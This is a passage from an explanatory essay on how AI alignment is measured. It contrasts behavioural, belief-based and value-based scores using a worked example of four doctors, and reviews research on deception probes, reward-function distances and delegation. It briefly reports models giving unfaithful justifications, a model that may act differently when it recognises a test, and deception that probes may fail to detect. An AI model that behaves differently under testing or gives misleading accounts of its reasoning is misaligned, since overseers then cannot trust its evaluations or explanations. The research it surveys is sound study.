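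Researchers usually need labelled examples of lies to train a probe, and always need them to check it. If the "lies" come from a model playing a dishonest character, the probe may learn to recognise role-play. If they come from a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, the probe may learn to recognise the model's reaction to the name. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have enough clear examples of strategic deception to find out whether a probe would detect it.

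Researchers can instead look for statements that the model believes are false, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone. They can get such examples more easily and do not have to determine the model's goal, but they still have to know its beliefs. If they labelled Gemini's claim to be Qwen as a known falsehood, and Gemini believed it, they would be training the probe with a wrong label.

Even with perfect labels, a probe can detect new cases of deception only if they have something in common with the labelled cases inside the model. Smith and colleagues compare a deceptive model to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these moves, but the program may not represent discovered attacks anywhere and may find each one through a separate search for the best move. People could likewise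 recognise a pattern in a language model's lies even if the lies share no internal signal that a probe could find.

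## What scores of alignment based on behaviour record

Researchers cannot yet read a model's beliefs and goals reliably from its internals, so they often score alignment by comparing what the model does with what people do or want. The same scores can compare any two agents. A difference in belief may lower a score, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the score works.

### Agreement on choices

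The simplest score is the agreement rate:

agreement rate = cases in which both agents choose the same action / all cases

In the earlier group of patients, tolerance for the drug multiplies every doctor's stake ratio by a factor that is above 0.5 for 60% of patients and above 2 for 30%. Doctors A and D have a product of 2 at normal tolerance, so they treat when the factor is above 0.5. Doctors B and C have a product of 0.5, so they treat when it is above 2. A and D therefore each disagree with B and C on 30% of patients, those whose factor is between 0.5 and 2.

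The last column of the table shows what happens if both doctors accept the same probability of illness for each patient, as in the register test. It assumes normal tolerance and risks spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Pair | Same beliefs | Same values | Agreement, own beliefs | Agreement, accepted risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | no | yes | 70% | 100% |
| A and C | yes | no | 70% | 67% |
| A and D | no | no | 100% | 78% |
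| B and C | no | no | 100% | 67% |
| B and D | yes | no | 70% | 78% |
| C and D | no | no | 70% | 44% |

When the doctors use their own beliefs, the only pairs that agree perfectly share neither beliefs nor values. Doctor A has the same agreement score with Doctor B, who shares A's values, as with Doctor C, who shares A's beliefs. When both doctors in each pair use the same risk estimates, only those with the same values agree about every patient.

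The rate also depends on which patients the researcher includes. If no patient had a factor between 0.5 and 2, all six pairs would agree every time when using their own beliefs. If every patient had a factor in that range, four of the pairs would never agree. A score of 70% therefore measures how often two doctors agree on a particular set of patients.

### Similarity of errors

A researcher who knows the right answers can instead ask whether two agents make mistakes in the same cases. Two accurate agents will often both be right by chance, so a common statistic, Cohen's kappa, makes an allowance for this:

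κ = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected)

Here "observed" is the share of cases in which the agents are both right or both wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if their errors were unrelated. Suppose laboratory results show that Doctor A made the right decision for 70% of patients and Doctor B for 60%, and that they were both right or both wrong for 70%. The expected share is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54 and the observed share is 0.7, so κ is about 0.35.

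With only two options, two doctors are both right or both wrong exactly when they make the same choice. The observed share is therefore the agreement rate, and Doctors A and D still get a perfect score of 1.

Shared errors are more informative about beliefs when the agents answer factual questions, want to answer correctly, and have many possible wrong answers. Two doctors who name the same wrong illness probably share a false belief. But treating a patient who turns out to be healthy may not reflect a false belief. Doctor A would treat someone with a 40% risk even if A knew the risk exactly, and most such patients are healthy. A researcher who counts those treatments as errors is partly measuring Doctor A's values.

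### A belief part and a value part

Taking logarithms turns the doctors' product into a sum:

ln(odds × stake ratio) = ln(odds) + ln(stake ratio)

The difference between two doctors then splits into a belief part and a value part. For example, Doctor D's odds are a quarter of Doctor A's, so the belief part is ln(1/4), or −1.386. D's stake ratio is four times A's, so the value part is ln(4), or +1.386.

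| Compared with Doctor A | Belief part | Value part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor B | −1.386 | 0 | −1.386 |
| Doctor C | 0 | −1.386 | −1.386 |
| Doctor D | −1.386 | +1.386 | 0 |

An observer can find the total from choices alone. Doctor A starts treating at a tolerance factor of 0.5 and Doctor B at 2, so the total is ln(0.5/2) = −1.386. But any split that adds up to the total fits the choices equally well, so the observer must learn one part another way, such as by asking the doctors for their probabilities. An error in that part causes an equal and opposite error in the other. If Doctor D reported a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.2, the parts would appear to be −1.099 and +1.099.

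When the difference in belief and the difference in values are both known, adding their sizes gives a score in which they cannot cancel. By this score, Doctor D is 2.77 from Doctor A, twice as far as Doctor B or C, although D is the only one of the three who always makes the same choice as A.

This calculation is an illustration, not a general method. It works because the doctors face two states and two actions, so one number summarises their beliefs and another their values. With three possible states of health, the advantage of treatment would be a sum of three products, and the logarithm of that sum does not split into separate terms for beliefs and values.

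### Distances between reward functions

Some scores compare reward functions directly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which gives a distance of zero to reward functions that differ only in ways that never change which policy is best.

One such difference is *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′. Here γ is the discount factor and Φ can be any function of the state. Over a long history the additions cancel, except for a term that depends on the starting state, which the agent cannot choose. The calculation of EPIC begins by removing any shaping. In the notation of *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024), each reward becomes

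*r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + E[γ*r*(*s*′, *A*, *S*′) − *r*(*s*, *A*, *S*′) − γ*r*(*S*, *A*, *S*′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the researcher chooses. The distance then depends on the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions:

distance = √(1 − ρ)/√2

The correlation ignores the zero point and unit of each scale. The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for exact opposites.

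The doctors make a single decision, so γ is 0, and the adjustment subtracts the average utility for each state of health from the utilities in that state. This leaves half the benefit and half the harm of treatment.

| | Treated, ill | Untreated, ill | Treated, well | Untreated, well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors A and B | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Doctor C | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Doctor D | 5 | −5 | −0.625 | 0.625 |

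If all four outcomes count equally, the EPIC distance from Doctor A is 0 for Doctor B, 0.32 for Doctor C and 0.17 for Doctor D. EPIC therefore distinguishes between Doctors A and D, who always agree. It treats Doctors A and B as identical, although they disagree about 30% of patients, because differences in belief do not affect the distance.

But the researcher's own choice of probabilities does affect the scores. If only a fifth of the cases in the comparison are ill patients, Doctors C and D are both 0.27 from Doctor A.

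These distances use the doctors' true utilities. An observer would first have to infer those utilities, and any mistake about the doctors' beliefs would carry over into the distances. Suppose a program assumes that every doctor gives illness a probability of 0.5. It can then explain Doctor D's choices with Doctor A's utilities, so the distance between A and D appears to be 0. It attributes Doctor C's stake ratio to Doctor B, so the distance between A and B appears to be 0.32. If the program also allows for irrationality, the same policy can fit opposite reward functions, which are the maximum distance apart.

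Researchers developed these distances mainly to check learned rewards against known ones. *STARC* (2023) points out that comparing the numbers directly can mislead, because two reward functions may be far apart numerically and still rank all policies the same way, or close together and rank them in opposite ways. For example, multiplying all of Doctor A's utilities by 100 would change the numbers but not the ranking. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that give both an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case regret from optimising the wrong reward function. Gleave and colleagues proved an upper bound of this kind for EPIC. They also found that the distance between learned and true rewards predicted how well policies trained on the learned rewards would do, even in new environments.

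The bounds cover policies that optimise the learned reward. Doctor B has the same values as Doctor A but makes worse decisions if the true probability of illness is 0.5, so a distance of zero guarantees little about an agent with false beliefs. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) makes another criticism, that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on cases unlike those in their training data, where the rewards may be inaccurate.

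### Misalignment in a population

In *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) score a population of people and AI systems by how likely two randomly chosen members are to have conflicting goals in a *problem area*, such as gun control or grocery shopping. For each pair of goals, they multiply the probability of drawing agents with those goals by the probability that the goals conflict.

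If each agent has one goal and any two different goals conflict, the score is

Σ 2*n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ/*N*²

where *n*ᵢ is the number of agents with goal *i*, *N* is the size of the population, and the sum covers each pair of different goals once.

Doctors A and D want to treat the original patient, while Doctors B and C do not, so the score for the four is 2 × 2 × 2/16 = 0.5. Kierans and colleagues describe drawing two different agents, which would give a probability of 2/3, but the formula allows the same agent to be drawn twice. The two probabilities are close in a large population.

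The score depends more on what the researcher counts as a goal. If the goal is the patient's good health, all four doctors share it and the score is 0. If each stake ratio counts as a separate goal, Doctors A and B share one while C and D each have their own, and the score is 0.625. So a difference in belief counts as misalignment if the researcher records what agents want to do rather than what they want to achieve.

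Kierans and colleagues describe their model as covering agents' "probability-weighted preferences between possible outcomes". But the probabilities in the formulas are the chance of drawing a pair of agents and the chance that two goals conflict. None of them represents an agent's belief about what an action will lead to.

In one example from Kierans and colleagues, a self-driving car meets a pedestrian on the road. Both want to avoid a collision, and this goal has a weight of 0.5 for the car and 0.9 for the pedestrian. Under the general definition, identical goals never conflict, so the misalignment score would be 0. Here, Kierans and colleagues leave out the conflict term and average the two weights, which gives 0.7. By this calculation, two agents who both gave the goal a weight of 1 would get the highest possible misalignment score, even though they did not differ at all. The calculation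 also leaves out what the car and the pedestrian expect each other to do, and a wrong guess could cause a crash however much both wanted to avoid one.

The approach's main strength is that it gives separate scores for different groups and subjects instead of a single verdict on a system. A shopper and a shop's recommendation program may have compatible goals for the weekly groceries but conflicting ones late at night, when the program promotes clearance goods that the shopper will regret buying. Kierans and colleagues leave open how to find out what an agent's goals are.

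### Stated values and chosen actions

An agent's choices can also be compared with its own statements. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked language models how far they agreed with 56 values, such as equality and social power, in 132 scenarios that combined 12 countries with 11 topics. In a separate task, the models chose between two actions, one expressing the value and the other rejecting it. Shen and colleagues averaged the answers to eight versions of each question. For scenario *i* and value *k*, the distance between the stated value *v* and the action *a* is

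*D*ᵢₖ = |*v*ᵢₖ − *a*ᵢₖ|

They also reduced each answer to "agree" or "disagree" and calculated an alignment rate, using a statistic called F1. They coded "disagree" as 1. On the usual convention, F1 is then

2*d*/(2*d* + *m*)

where *d* is the number of cases in which the model rejected the value in both tasks and *m* is the number of mismatches.

Among the tested models, which came out between 2023 and 2025, GPT-4o-mini had the highest average rate, 0.564, and GPT-3.5-turbo the lowest, 0.179. The formula gives no credit for cases in which a model accepted the value both times, so these rates are not percentages of matching answers. GPT-4o-mini's statements and actions differed in only 1,144 of 7,392 cases, or about 15%.

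An agent's actions may differ from its stated values because of what it believes the actions will do. In the dataset, one action that represents social power is deciding which health-care provider one's family visits and making sure everyone follows the recommendations. A model might reject social power and still choose this action because it expects the family to be healthier for it. Similarly, Doctor C can sincerely object to needless treatment and still treat a patient who is very probably ill.

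Several models, including GPT-4o-mini, tended to score lower for African and Asian countries than for North America and Europe. The models may have applied their values less consistently there, or they may have expected the actions to have different consequences. The score cannot separate these explanations, because Shen and colleagues did not ask the models what they expected. Some mismatches may also come from the labels, since human annotators judged only 88% of the sampled actions to be correct.

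### When to let another agent decide

Someone deciding whether to rely on an agent may care more about whether its decisions will turn out well than about how similar it is to them. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies a person, called the principal, who can either make a decision or leave it to an agent. The principal has beliefs π and utilities *u*, and may be unsure of the agent's beliefs *P* and utilities *V*. Both maximise expected utility.

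The principal should be willing to delegate every problem if, for every set of options and every option *a* in it,

E_π[*u*(the agent's choice)] ≥ E_π[*u*(*a*)]

An earlier theorem by Dorst and colleagues shows that, if the principal and agent share their utilities, this requires *total trust*, meaning that whenever the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least *t*, the principal must also expect it to be at least *t*.

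Herrmann and colleagues extend the result to agents whose utilities may differ. Write *K* for the information that the agent has a particular combination of beliefs and utilities. Their theorem states that the principal should delegate every problem if and only if, for every possible *K* and any two options *a* and *b*,

if E_π[*u*(*a*) | *K*] > E_π[*u*(*b*) | *K*], then E_*P*[*V*(*a*)] > E_*P*[*V*(*b*)]

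In other words, if the principal would strictly prefer *a* after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must strictly prefer it too. The theorem also implies agreement in belief. For any events *X* and *Y*,

if *P*(*X*) > *P*(*Y*), then π(*X* | *K*) ≥ π(*Y* | *K*)

To see why the preferences must agree, suppose that after learning *K* the principal would prefer *a* but the agent would choose *b*. We can then construct a problem whose two options are *a* and *b* if *K* is true and are identical otherwise. The principal would expect to lose by delegating this problem, so would not be willing to delegate every problem. Agreement in belief follows from choices between two bets that pay the same prize, one if *X* happens and the other if *Y* does.

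The proof also assumes that the agent knows its own beliefs and utilities, and that options can be freely combined by taking one in some states and another in the rest. If the agent is indifferent between two options, it must have some chance of choosing either. Finally, the principal must prefer one outcome to another, with both available in every state.

The theorem also assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state, as in Savage's theory. Without this assumption, delegating everything would still require agreement in preference, but not in belief. Suppose Doctor A would still give illness a probability of 0.5 after learning everything about Doctor D, who gives it 0.2, but their expected utilities are the same for every action. Doctor A then loses nothing by letting Doctor D decide every problem, even though A thinks illness is more likely than two heads in two coin tosses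 (a probability of 0.25) and D thinks it is less likely.

Delegating a limited set of problems requires much less agreement. In Herrmann and colleagues' example, a principal gives rain a probability of 0.5 and will face one bet, which costs *x* and pays 1 if it rains. The agent shares the principal's utilities and gives rain a probability of either 0.6 or 0.4. The principal considers the agent reliable but badly underconfident, and is sure it will rain if the agent's probability is 0.6 and stay dry if it is 0.4.

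If the price *x* is between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent accepts the bet exactly when it will rain. At any higher price both would refuse, and at any lower price both would accept, so the principal never loses by delegating. At a price of 0.55, the principal would refuse the bet and get nothing, while delegating has an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225. Even so, they would disagree about some bets if the principal learned the agent's probability. If the principal learned that it was 0.6, the principal would want to accept at a price of 0.9, and the agent would refuse.

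Differences in values can be acceptable in the same way if the agent knows enough. In another of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it shut and get 0. Her expected gain from opening it is 2. Bob can rule out one of the wrong amounts before choosing, but he values opening the box at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability. If Alice lets Bob decide, she can expect 2.33 if he shares her values but only 1.92 with his actual values, so she should decide for herself. If his valuation differed from hers by only 0.5 in either direction, he would make the same choices as someone who shared her values, and Alice should delegate.

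Herrmann and colleagues also consider an agent's *reach*, meaning the problems and options it can access. An agent that shares the principal's beliefs and values may be worth using because it can find better opportunities, and one with access to more harmful options may not be.

### Differences in representation

So far, the agents have described the situation in the same terms and disagreed only about probabilities or utilities. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) describes another source of disagreement, differences in how agents represent what they are judging. The paper calls these differences *misalignment*, a narrower meaning than the word usually has in AI safety, and contrasts them with *divergence* between judgements. The divergence between two people's beliefs about a statement *S* can be measured as |P₁(*S*) − P₂(*S*)|.

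Early astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe and those who put the Sun there had quite different models, but they made very similar predictions about where the planets would appear in the sky.

Researchers often measure representations by asking people how similar items are, then correlating the answers. Suppose two doctors rate the similarity of three complaints from 0 to 1.

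| Pair of complaints | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain after meals and heartburn | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Chest pain after meals and angina | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Heartburn and angina | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The correlation is about −0.71. The doctors may still give the same advice to every current patient with chest pain after meals. But if they learned of a new drug for heartburn, only the first doctor would be likely to consider it for those patients.

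Representations also affect how people respond to evidence. Earlier, Doctors A and D always stopped treating at the same moment because they agreed about the strength of each test result. Suppose instead that two doctors both start with odds of 1 that a patient is ill, then read a report saying so. One thinks such a report is four times as likely if the patient is ill, and the other thinks it is four times as likely if the patient is well. Their odds of illness become 4 and 0.25. Oktar and colleagues argue that people whose beliefs diverge in this way can both be reasoning correctly, so giving them more of the same evidence may widen the disagreement.

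Oktar and colleagues define representation broadly enough to include causal beliefs, trust in institutions and moral commitments. A difference in trust is also a difference in belief about how an institution's reports relate to the truth. But if one doctor distinguishes two illnesses that another regards as one, their probabilities refer to different sets of states, and a researcher has to translate between the two sets before comparing the doctors' beliefs or utilities.

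Kierans and colleagues describe a language model that moderates a forum and blocks an Italian user's opinion on gun control, which is ordinary in Italy but outside the American mainstream. They count this as a conflict between the user's goal of taking part and the model's goal of keeping out toxic content. But both might want a civil forum and disagree only about which opinions are extreme.

Oktar and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from human feedback as a way of reducing divergence, since it trains a model to give answers that people approve of. They warn that it may leave differences in representation in place and make them harder to detect. They cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who gave language models ambiguous stories about a crime with two suspects and swapped the suspects' race and gender. The models consistently blamed the suspect who fitted a stereotype, then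 justified the choice with irrelevant details from the story.

### Whether behaviour is enough

For some purposes, a user only needs to know how an agent behaves. If a hospital wants treatment decisions for patients like those in the first group, Doctors A and D are interchangeable. Comparing their choices also avoids assumptions about whether they are rational, whether they report probabilities honestly and whether they have a true belief at all. The case for scoring behaviour alone is strongest when future cases resemble the tested ones, the agents will keep the same information, and mistakes do little harm. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could then learn by trial and error when to delegate, but they consider this less suitable as the stakes rise.

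Someone who wants to change an agent's decisions has to know more than its agreement rate. Doctors B and C both agree with Doctor A 70% of the time, but sharing A's test result would raise B's rate to 100% and would not raise C's.

Better information can also reduce agreement. Suppose the true probability of illness is 0.5, and Doctor D comes to accept it. Doctor D's product rises from 2 to 8, so D now treats every patient with a tolerance factor above 1/8. If that includes 80% of patients, D's agreement with Doctor A falls from 100% to 80%. Improving a model's knowledge could likewise reduce its agreement with people if a false belief had been hiding a difference in values.

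Defenders of behavioural scores can reply that any difference that matters will eventually affect some choice, so researchers should test a wider range of cases. This is a good reply when researchers can run the relevant tests in advance. To choose those tests, they need some idea of how beliefs and values might differ, because varying patients' tolerance for the drug would never separate Doctors A and D, however many patients they included. The agent must also behave in the test as it would elsewhere, and a model that recognises the test may not.

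Separate measures of belief and value are most useful for correcting an agent, predicting its choices after it learns something new, and deciding whether to give it a wide range of problems. A user who wants an agent's forecasts as well as its decisions also needs to know its beliefs. Comparing representations matters most when people and AI systems have to work together. Oktar and colleagues expect similar representations to help there, but note that an algorithm can do well on a single task without representing it as people do.
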